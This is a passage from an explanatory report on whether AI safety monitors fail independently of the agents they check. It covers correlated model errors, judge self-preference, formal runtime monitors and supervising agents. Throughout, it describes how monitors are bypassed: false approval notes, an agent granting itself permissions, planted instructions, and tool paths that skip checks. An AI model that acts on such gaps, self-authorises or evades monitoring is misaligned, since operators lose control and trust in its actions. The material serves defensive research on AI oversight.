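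About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers used the angle between three points to check whether they lie on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification after an earlier experiment, and they did not think it caused the shared faults. All the common faults they had found so far involved programs from both universities, so a course at one of them could not explain the faults either. When asked what they had found most difficult, the students gave very similar answers.

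The experiment led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small for the programmers to find very different solutions. They also cited a six-program experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which identical faults were rare.

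In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the experiment with six programs had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and some of Knight and Leveson's programs did so because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. An AI monitor and the agent it checks can also fail on the same task for different reasons. The agent may break a rule because it trusts the shared notes, while the monitor misses the violation because the record is too long.

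The reply gives one side of the dispute, but it also reports that a NASA-led group, which included Kelly, tested 20 other programs and likewise rejected independence. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce the faults that cause correlated failures.

According to the reply, using three programs instead of one still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment by a factor of about 17. A single program failed on about 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, while a group of three failed on about 0.004 per cent. But if the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.0001 per cent, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of more than 30. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and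 recommended caution in systems where a failure could kill people.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

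Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the difference was fairly small. After adjustment for accuracy, agreement between such models was 2.2 percentage points higher on HELM and 6.6 points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Agreement exceeded chance by 27 points on HELM and 30 on Hugging Face, so most of the excess remained between models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

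More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer who replaces a weak monitor with a strong one from another company should therefore expect fewer errors overall, but the remaining errors may overlap more with a strong agent's.

These figures relate most directly to a monitor that works out its own answer and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. Such a monitor misses an error when both models are wrong in the same way:

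miss rate = P(monitor wrong | agent wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

For example, suppose the monitor is wrong on half the questions that the agent gets wrong. If their answers match 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the monitor misses 30 per cent of the agent's errors. If wrong answers matched only by chance, it would miss 17 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested judges of this kind and found that they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company or family. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

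The agent has to repair the database, while a monitor for the approval rule only has to check whether the approval log contains the right incident number. Because the tasks differ, the monitor's errors could overlap less with the agent's than the models' errors do in these figures. But they could also overlap more, because the monitor may read misleading text from the agent, whereas the models on the leaderboards answered separately.

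Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on a multiple-choice benchmark. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to shared errors, but weak models may also have outvoted strong ones. A company could instead block an action if any monitor flags it. This would catch more violations, but each added monitor would also add false alarms.

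### Measuring similarity

Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

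κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It is calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided don't count as complete opposites. The expected agreement c_exp is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. If the models' average probabilities for the correct option are p₁ and p₂, and every question has k options, then

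c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models choose the correct option, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong one. If two models each choose the correct option with probability 0.8 on four-option questions, c_exp is 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.76, κ is about 0.31. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative κ means they agree less often. Unlike a measure that only records whether each model is right, CAPA does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

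Goel and colleagues used this measure to study nine judges and 39 other models on difficult questions. The judges used their own knowledge to mark free-text answers as correct or incorrect. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlations between similarity and score were still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate in the multiple-choice version of the test.

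A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model it judges will mark that answer correct, even if it does not recognise or prefer related models. Measuring how often the two make the same mistakes may therefore be more useful than choosing a judge with a different name or developer.

In a comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar across developers as models became more accurate. They warn that this could produce shared blind spots when people rely on AI models for oversight. However, their results are correlations, and their similarity scores, like most of Kim and colleagues' data, come from multiple-choice questions. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in 2026 models.

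### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own output over another model's when it acts as a judge. It differs from self-attribution bias, which depends on whether the conversation presents an action as the model's own. Self-preference would be a good reason to use a different model as the monitor, even when the monitor runs in a fresh session.

Measuring it is difficult because a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it doesn't know the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline for this. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than a reference model, and measured the probability that the judge would nevertheless vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also done worse than the reference,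 and asked the judge again. The difference estimates self-preference:

Δ = P(judge votes for its own bad answer) − P(judge votes for another model's bad answer)

They applied the baseline to data from four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. Of the earlier findings, 51 per cent remained statistically significant. On average, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

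The results varied considerably between models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4 per cent and for other models' wrong answers with 42.1 per cent, so a considerable bias remained. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two probabilities were almost equal, at 35.5 and 35.2 per cent. Larger models tended to prefer their own answers more than smaller ones did. Asking the judges to reason before voting did not consistently reduce this preference.

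One weakness of the baseline is that two bad answers may be bad for different reasons or to different degrees. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results. For subjective tasks such as translation, they used other language models to pick the better answer, and these models may have had their own biases. The models tested were also fairly old, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family.

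The 10.4 per cent is the part of the measured bias that authorship might explain. The rest occurred even when the judge had not written the answer. Using a different model as the monitor removes this remaining bias only if that model can recognise the right answer on questions that the agent gets wrong. In the covariance formula, this means m(x) has to be low where a(x) is high.

### Does a second model find different errors?

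Song tested this with reviews of code and documents, and distinguishes four kinds of independence. Two of them are context and model independence. A reviewer has temporal independence if it reviews the work only once, with no memory of earlier rounds, and structural independence if it is not subordinate to the author. Song treats information restriction, such as withholding the user's original request, as a separate choice.

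The experiment reused the artifacts and the 150 planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Song added reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The total, including the earlier reviews by Claude, was 900 sessions under ten conditions. The table shows the average F1 (in per cent) for reviews in a fresh session.

| Reviewer | With the original request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
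| Claude Opus 4.6, same model as the author | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest scores, but they were not significantly above Claude's 28.6 per cent. The study may have been too small to detect a difference, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude, even though it comes from another company.

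A different model looks more useful when two reviews are combined. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 per cent), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7 per cent). The difference was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points).

However, the GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews together. The gain may therefore come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. To check this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts where every session worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that was not significant (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

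The design cannot separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of the reviewer's capability, because each level of capability had only one reviewing model and Claude had written everything under review. A better test would have several models of similar ability review their own and each other's work. If they still found more errors in each other's work than in their own, the difference between the models would be a more likely explanation.

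In Song's headline comparison, the two models missed the same errors more often than independence predicts. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 94 × 86 / 150 = 54 errors, but both missed 65. The models did find partly different errors, since both found only 35 of the 85 that at least one of them found. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7 to 58.0 per cent.

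The comparison has further weaknesses. Song chose this comparison after collecting the data and used the first run of each condition. Claude's reviews found 56 errors in one run but only 37 and 29 in the others, so the results depend heavily on which runs are paired. Claude's reviews also come from *Cross-Context Review*, so the doubts about their records and scoring apply here too. In a check on public data from another benchmark, with older models, mixing models increased the share of errors found by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The tasks differed, so Song doesn't count this as a failed replication.

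Withholding the original request raised the average F1 by 2.2 points for Gemini Pro and 3.0 for Gemini Flash, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song suggests that a reviewer without the request has to judge the work on its own merits, and may notice contradictions it would miss while checking the work against the request. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the gain for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.

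This result may not hold for a monitor that decides whether an action is authorised. Song's reviewers looked for mistakes in a finished artifact, and a reader can find many of those without knowing what the user asked for. Anthropic's classifier needed the user's messages to recognise permitted actions.

The best reviewer also seemed to depend on the type of work. On code, Claude's fresh reviews scored 40.7 per cent and GPT-5.4's at most 37.2 per cent. On technical documents, every condition with a different model did better than every condition with Claude. Song did not test these differences either, but they illustrate how an average across types of work may hide which ones a monitor is useful for.

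A different model can also introduce new false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps or biases in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool associated with the author's model as nonexistent. A monitor could likewise block a permitted command because it did not recognise the tool.

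## Do external monitors with formal rules avoid the problem?

A monitor can be a short program instead of a language model. For the approval rule, the program can check whether the approval log contains the incident number in a repair request. An agent's explanation cannot change the result, and the program has no work of its own to favor. It can still miss a violation if somebody wrote the wrong rule or if it receives the wrong events, and it has no effect on an action that the system carries out without running the check.

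### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked on this problem long before there were AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the reference monitor, which decides whether a user or program may use a file or another resource. The study, written for the Electronic Systems Division of the US Air Force, led to three requirements that engineers still use:

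- The system must invoke the monitor on every access.
- The users and programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

A language-model monitor can meet the first two requirements, but nobody can analyse a large model thoroughly enough to meet the third. A rule checker for approvals can meet all three. However, the code that reads the incident numbers and holds the requests must also be small, and it may be much longer than the rule.

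Engineers also have to decide where the monitor runs. An inline monitor, built into the program it checks, can observe more of that program, while an external monitor is harder to disable. In 2003 Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum proposed a way to detect intruders on a computer that combined good visibility with isolation. They ran the computer as a virtual machine, which is simulated in software, and placed the monitor outside it. The monitor could read the virtual machine's memory, but an intruder inside could not easily reach the monitor. The drawback was that the monitor received raw memory and had to interpret it. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a monitor that reads the approval service and the database directly instead of relying on an agent's description of them.

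A single external monitor can become impractical when there are many agents. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, put an enforcer on board each agent in a grid to prevent collisions. Each enforcer could change only its own agent's path, and nearby agents shared their plans. With 50 agents on a 50 × 50 grid, working out a correction took a few seconds per agent. Computing one central enforcer in advance was infeasible beyond four agents on a 5 × 5 grid. But the method covers only rules that the whole system obeys whenever each group of communicating agents obeys them, which excludes a joint transfer limit for two agents that never communicate.

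External monitors for messages between agents also predate language-model agents. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) monitored a system that helped hospital staff allocate beds. A component copied every message between agents and sent it to a separate monitor, which checked it against a formal rule. After a violation, the system informed a monitor agent, which warned the agents involved. The external monitor did not block any messages, and any recovery depended on how the agents responded to the warning.

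One of the two rules in this case study required an agent to answer a question before the conversation moved on:

{let ag1, ag2; question(ag1, ag2) answer(ag2, ag1)}*

The first message fixes who ag1 and ag2 are, the next must be ag2's answer to ag1, and the star allows the exchange to repeat with other agents. Read literally, the formula also forbids a third agent from asking a fourth anything before the first answer arrives. The monitor would therefore raise a false alarm if two conversations overlapped. Engelmann and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates, so the study shows how to connect such a monitor but not how well it works.

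### From a rule to a blocked action

An engineer can enforce a temporal rule by turning it into a state machine, a set of states with conditions for moving between them. The approval rule needs one machine per incident. Each machine starts as "waiting" and moves to "approved" when the approval service records an approval for its incident. When an agent requests a repair, the decision point holds the request and checks the state of that incident's machine. It releases the request if the state is "approved" and blocks it if the state is "waiting".

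The table follows the trace from the incident-response system, with two further events at the end.

| Event | Incident 17 | Incident 18 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval service approves incident 17 | Approved | – | – |
| An agent requests a restart for incident 17 | Approved | – | Release |
| The diagnosing agent opens incident 18 and writes "restart approved" in the notes | Approved | Waiting | – |
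| An agent requests a restart for incident 18 | Approved | Waiting | Block |
| An engineer approves incident 18 through the service | Approved | Approved | – |
| The agent requests the restart again | Approved | Approved | Release |

The note about incident 18 has no effect because the machine changes state only on events from the approval service.

The last row depends on a design choice. A machine for the original formula would have a third state, "violated", and enter it permanently at the first unapproved request. If the system blocked every request while the machine was in that state, it would refuse the restart for incident 18 even after the engineer approved it. Ferrando's distinction between attempts and effects avoids this. The decision point checks whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened, while a second monitor can keep a permanent record of the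 forbidden attempt. Resetting the machine after every blocked request does not always work, because it may erase an approval or the withdrawal of one.

Blocking is only one way to enforce a rule. In *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions*, Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2018) model the monitor as a go-between that can suppress, insert or replace events. In their example, a server must answer each request before it accepts the next. The monitor lets a request through, then suppresses further requests until the server has answered. They prove that a program can generate correct suppressing monitors from formulas in a part of their logic that expresses safety properties.

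Their model also has a default that would be dangerous for AI agents. If the monitor has no instructions for an event, it lets the event through and stops enforcing the rule from then on. In the incident-response system, one call to a newly installed tool could switch off the approval check.

### Four conditions for prevention

Ferrando states when a decision point guarantees that no violation takes effect. Let L be the set of all permitted sequences of effects, including the empty sequence. Any beginning of a permitted sequence must also be permitted. If u is the sequence completed so far and x is the effect that an agent has requested, the decision point releases x only if

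ux ∈ L

where ux is the sequence u followed by x. At the start nothing has happened, so the sequence is permitted. A blocked request leaves it unchanged, and a released one extends it to another permitted sequence. By induction, the system never completes a forbidden sequence. For the approval rule, the model must also represent the approvals.

The argument needs four conditions. The table gives an example of what can go wrong without each of them.

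| Condition | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Every effect passes through a decision point | An agent restarts the database with a shell script instead of the repair tool |
| Checks and effects happen one at a time | An approval covers one restart, but two simultaneous requests both find it unused |
| A mandatory check rejects every forbidden request before its release | The check classes a destructive command as diagnostic, or its verdict arrives after the restart |
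| A rejection or a failure of the check actually blocks the action | The monitor crashes and the system runs the command without a verdict |

When a monitor crashes, the system can either let the action through (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed), and choosing between them is a policy decision. A fail-closed system could block an urgent, properly approved repair during an outage, but only a fail-closed system satisfies the fourth condition.

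The first condition is easy to get wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations. One rule forbids sharing casualty records with unauthorised partners. Three tools, which created, copied and summarised records, could place a record somewhere without being checked against this rule. An agent could get around it by copying a record straight to a forbidden computer, or by opening a channel to that computer before creating the record.

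An audit found one of these gaps, a test with reordered steps found another, and a live agent came across the third by accident. The researchers then wrote a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden place using each of the five tools that can place records, and all five now reject the attempt. A proof about the rule could not have revealed these gaps, because the rule was correct and the tools bypassed it.

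### Two monitors for one workflow

Ferrando's software, AgenticRV, connects different kinds of monitors to the same agents. Adapters record what happens in the agents' workflow, tool use and messages to other agents, and convert it into events in a common format. Each monitor receives its own selection of these events. A decision manager translates the monitors' verdicts into a common vocabulary and combines them, and the adapter then releases or blocks the action. An adapter can block only actions that it holds while awaiting the decision. For example, AgenticRV can block a task request to a remote agent, but it can't control what that agent does after receiving the task.

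In Ferrando's main experiment, two monitors checked a workflow built with LangGraph, a framework for agent systems. Before a repair, the temporal monitor required an approval at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three steps old. It also blocked reports labelled secret. The other monitor was an ordinary program that read each report's destination and text. It allowed only listed destinations and rejected any report containing a particular phrase that stood for a secret key.

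Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences with each combination of monitors. They contained 34 decisions about tool calls, six of them on forbidden requests.

| Active monitors | Forbidden requests carried out (of 6) | Permitted requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unlisted destination and a secret report with a false label. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. The two monitors had different information, and each caught the violations the other missed. However, Ferrando designed the sequences so that each monitor would miss something, so the result shows that the combination works as intended but does not estimate how many violations by real agents it would catch.

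Ferrando also compared the temporal monitor with a separately written program on every sequence of up to four steps, each one of six possible events. The two gave the same verdict at all 5,910 steps. A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, then chose the actions in four further runs. The monitor allowed the permitted repair and report, and blocked the repairs without a valid approval and the report containing a secret. The model could write a note explaining its action, but the monitor never received it.

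The framework adds little delay. At a tool call, the first monitor added about 0.28 milliseconds and eight monitors added about 0.87 milliseconds. These monitors returned a verdict immediately, so the figures leave out the time a real check would take.

### Violations spread over several steps

A rule that checks each tool call separately can miss a violation made up of permitted steps. Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with a protective medical marking, which may not carry anything outside its medical function. An agent requests the marking and plans a route across the front line. It then adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo list's free text but leaves the cargo field as "cargo". Finally, the aircraft crosses the line. To block the crossing, a monitor has to store the marking, track the aircraft's position and read the free text.

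The monitor built by Kekatos and colleagues has separate checks for place, for order and time, and for text. The check for place covers both the aircraft and the data. It treats computers as points in a network and works out which ones a record could reach. If opening a channel would make a forbidden computer reachable, the monitor blocks the channel before any record moves. Kekatos and colleagues show that no single formula in the temporal logic they use can express this kind of reachability for networks of every size. An engineer could list all paths through a small fixed network, but the list would become wrong as soon as an agent opened a new channel.

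Each check returns one of four verdicts: "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated". The "presumably" verdicts rest on a heuristic, here a list of suspicious words. The monitor combines the checks by taking the worst verdict. Before the agent's action takes effect, the monitor tries it on a copy of the simulated world and evaluates the result.

The researchers tested this with nine attacks and nine harmless sequences of actions. They also wrote a simpler monitor that evaluated each call without any history, in the style of AgentSpec, an earlier system for enforcing rules on agents.

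| Checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless sequences with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three | 78% | 0% |
| Place and time | 56% | 0% |
| Time and text | 44% | 0% |
| Place and text | 33% | 0% |
| All three, blocking only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also blocking presumed violations | 0% | 0% |
| One call at a time, without history | 67% | 33% |

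None of the attacks succeeded, but there were only nine, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack success rate reaches 29.9 per cent. In 400 randomly varied scenarios, the full monitor missed no attacks and blocked no harmless sequences, with upper confidence limits of 1.8 and 2.0 per cent for the two error rates. But all these scenarios varied attacks that the researchers had designed against their own rules. The researchers also wrote the simpler monitor, so its poor result does not measure the performance of AgentSpec itself.

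MonPoly, a separately developed monitoring program, ran the same rules to test the check for order and time. In 18 evacuation sequences with 32 points in time, the check and MonPoly reported violations only at the same six points. A third program, DejaVu, found five of the six. It received a version of the rules without time limits, so it could not detect that an urgent evacuation had started too late.

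The agreement is good evidence that the researchers' program evaluates these rules correctly. It is weaker evidence that the rules are right, because all the programs used translations of the same rules and the same record of events. A mistake in the rules or the record would affect every program's results, as a mistake in a shared specification would affect separately written programs. The comparison also left out the checks for place and text, for which the researchers had only their own implementations.

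Randomly generated scenarios exposed a mistake in a rule. One check looked up a permission by the type of destination, while another used the partner's name. As a result, the monitor refused to open a channel in all 33 harmless cases where the permission existed. The hand-written attack never included a permission, so it could not reveal the mistake.

A monitor that prevents violations can also stop missions from succeeding. In 400 simulated runs, a simple planner that did not know the rules broke them in 77 per cent of runs without the monitor and in none with it. However, the share of runs in which the planner delivered the casualty's record fell from 100 to 85 per cent, because in 60 runs it could not reach any permitted facility and gave up. When Llama 3.2 3B did the planning, planted instructions led it to break the rules in six of 12 runs without the monitor and in none of 12 with it.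 The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per run when there were no planted instructions, although the model could then try another way.

### AgentSpec and ProbGuard

AgentSpec has its own rule language, in which, as Ferrando describes it, a rule combines a trigger, one or more predicates and an enforcement action. For the approval rule, the trigger could be a repair request, the predicate could check that the incident has no approval, and the enforcement action could block the request. The developers tested AgentSpec on several kinds of language-model agents, and it can work with different agent frameworks.

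Such a rule responds when a violation is imminent. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that tries to intervene earlier. They write that AgentSpec needs hand-made rules for each task, and that rules written by a language model may be incomplete or wrong. AgentSpec's developers also worked on ProbGuard, so the criticism comes from people who know AgentSpec well.

ProbGuard learns how an agent usually behaves. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts followed another in earlier runs. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

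P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

where n_ij is the number of observed moves from i to j, n_i is the number of all observed moves from i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it has not happened yet. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The monitor uses these probabilities to compute the chance that the robot will stay safe. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen. At each step, the robot returns and turns the stove off with probability 0.7, stays away with probability 0.2 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1. If the robot is safe once the stove is off, the probability s of staying safe satisfies s = 0.7 + 0.2s, so s = 0.875. The monitor would intervene if the minimum acceptable probability were 0.9, but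 not if it were 0.7.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent. They compared stopping the agent with adding a warning to its prompt, at a required probability of 0.9.

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |

When ProbGuard stopped the agent, it prevented most unsafe outcomes but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved much more of the work, but the agent can misunderstand or ignore a warning. The warning version therefore does not meet Ferrando's condition that a rejection must block the action.

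The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard gave some warning before every violation. With a required probability of 0.7, the warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though the shortest would be of no use to most systems.

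ProbGuard reads facts about the surroundings instead of the agent's explanations, but it still depends on the agent because its probabilities come from the agent's earlier behaviour. It does not update these probabilities during use, and if a company replaces the agent's model, the new agent may take risks that the old one never took. Wang and Wei also learned each chain from only 30 runs. Their mathematical guarantee of prediction accuracy would require at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests, and it assumes that the chosen facts describe the situation well enough.

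### How dependence returns

A rule checker loses much of its independence if it accepts the agent's own claims as evidence. If the repairing agent can fill in a field called "approved", the checker will reach the wrong verdict even though it compares the right fields. In one of Ferrando's tests, a report contained a claim that it had been approved, but the monitor blocked the report because it accepted only completed calls to the approval tool as evidence of approval.

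An agent can also produce genuine-looking evidence through an official tool. Kekatos and colleagues found that their agent could use the tools that grant permissions, so it could authorise itself to release a record. Their event format already had a field for who performed each action, but the monitor did not use it. They changed the monitor to accept only permissions granted by someone other than the agent. This may not be enough in a multi-agent system, because the repairing agent could ask the diagnosing agent to grant the permission. The rule would have to name the people or services whose approval counts.

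The monitor may also share a process with the agent, since AgenticRV can run it either in the agent's program or as a separate service reached over a network. A separate service protects the monitor's code, but the LangGraph adapter that holds the action still runs with the agents. A fault in the adapter could release the action regardless of the verdict. The incident-response system would be stronger if the database rejected a restart until the approval service confirmed it.

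The model behind the agents may also have drafted the rules. Suppose a company asks it to turn "no repair without approval" into a formal rule. If the model treats a colleague's note as an approval, the checker will apply that mistake consistently, and the agents are likely to make it too. Bollig's coding agent made a comparable mistake when it wrote a rule about the wrong agent's history. A person can inspect a short formal rule before anyone uses it, which is much easier than inspecting a language model's judgement. But the inspection has to include the code that turns raw events into the facts in the rule. In Ferrando's incident-response example, this code was 57 lines long for a single monitor, while the formula fits on one or two.

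### Requirements that are hard to formalise

Some requirements depend on what a text means or what somebody intends. Kekatos and colleagues point out that misusing a protective marking may count as perfidy under the law of war, depending on intent. Their monitor cannot establish intent, so it blocks the crossing based on the marking, the cargo and the position. It also can't express the requirement that a casualty eventually reach a surgical facility, because it checks only the past and the present.

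Trustworthy labels can replace some judgements about meaning. In a further test, the researchers switched off the check for text but supplied the labels it would have produced. The other two checks then stopped every attack in an application for handling personal data under European law, but a third of the attacks in the evacuation tests still succeeded. Nobody can label a summary that the agent has not yet written, and the available labels did not describe the content of a cargo list's free text. The full monitor detected such cases with a word list, which is easy to evade by rephrasing.

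A language model could replace the word list. In the four-verdict design, its judgement would count only as a presumption, which the system can block or pass to a person. The formal checks would still produce the definite verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues suggest a classifier with a known error rate for this role but have not tested one. Claude Code's auto mode already combines fixed rules for routine actions with a language-model classifier for riskier ones.

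How the two parts are connected affects how much independence remains. In the incident-response system, a language model could decide whether a command is a repair and pass its answer to the approval checker. If it wrongly classes 10 per cent of unapproved repairs as diagnostics, the checker will miss at least those 10 per cent, however exact its rule is. Alternatively, the checker could require approval for every command that can change the database, while the language model could only block further commands. A violation would then take effect only if both let it through:

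P(undetected) = P(checker misses) × P(model misses | checker misses)

In this second design, a misled model can't cancel a block by the checker, but engineers would have to approve harmless changes that the first design might have let through.

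## What happens when the supervisor is one of the agents?

A supervising agent takes part in the system it watches. In the incident-response system, it could be a fourth agent that reads the shared notes and can cancel a restart. Unlike a rule checker, it can detect a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. But it reads the same messages as the agents it supervises, so it may be misled by the same false statements.

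### Where a supervisor can sit

A supervising agent can be a peer that watches its neighbours, a sentinel that reads the message channel, or an orchestrator that assigns work and then checks it.

| Supervisor | What it observes | Typical powers | What it shares with the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Nearby agents and their surroundings | Correct or stop a neighbour | The environment and usually the goal |
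| Sentinel | Messages, sometimes also tool calls and shared memory | Raise an alarm, hold a message, have an agent quarantined | The messages, including false ones |
| Orchestrator | The plan, its own instructions and the results that agents report | Assign work, accept or reject results | The goal, the plan and its own earlier decisions |

In incident 18, a peer next to the repairing agent would see the restart request but might not see who wrote "restart approved". A sentinel would see that the diagnosing agent wrote it, but could not check whether it was true unless the sentinel was connected to the approval service. The orchestrator may have told the repairing agent to go ahead, in which case it would be checking its own instruction. Khullar and colleagues did not test orchestrators, but they found that models were lenient in a similar situation, when rating what they had just done.

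He, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *SentinelAgent* that an orchestrator's mistake can spread through the whole system even if every other agent follows its own instructions. A hierarchy may still cope well with mistakes made lower down. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three structures after inserting errors into agents' responses. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent when one agent stood above two others that talked to each other, and by 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other structures. These figures measure how well the group did its task, so they don't show whether the agent at the top noticed the errors.

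### Drones that watch their neighbours

Tamang and Bora (2025), in *Enforcement Agents*, tested peer supervision in a simulation. Six drones defend a zone in the middle of a map, and new enemies appear every 15 steps. One randomly chosen drone is malicious and ignores enemies. An enforcer looks for drones that fail to react to a nearby enemy and switches them back to normal behaviour. The defence succeeds if the zone holds for 1,200 steps.

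Tamang and Bora ran 30 episodes each with zero, one and two enforcers. The success rate they report for one enforcer does not match their log.

| Enforcers | Stated success rate | Successes in the log | Episodes in the log with a corrected drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4% | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 4 |
| 2 | 26.7% | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 19 |

Two successes in 27 episodes would give a rate of 7.4 per cent, so the summary may come from a different set of runs. The stated average length of an episode with one enforcer is 263.5 steps, but the average in the log is about 205. One success in 30 is too close to none to show that a single enforcer helps. Eight successes are harder to attribute to chance, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 14 to 44 per cent.

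With two enforcers, the defence failed in 11 of the 19 episodes in which they had corrected the malicious drone. The correction may have come too late, or even six healthy drones may often fail. The experiment had no condition without a malicious drone, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

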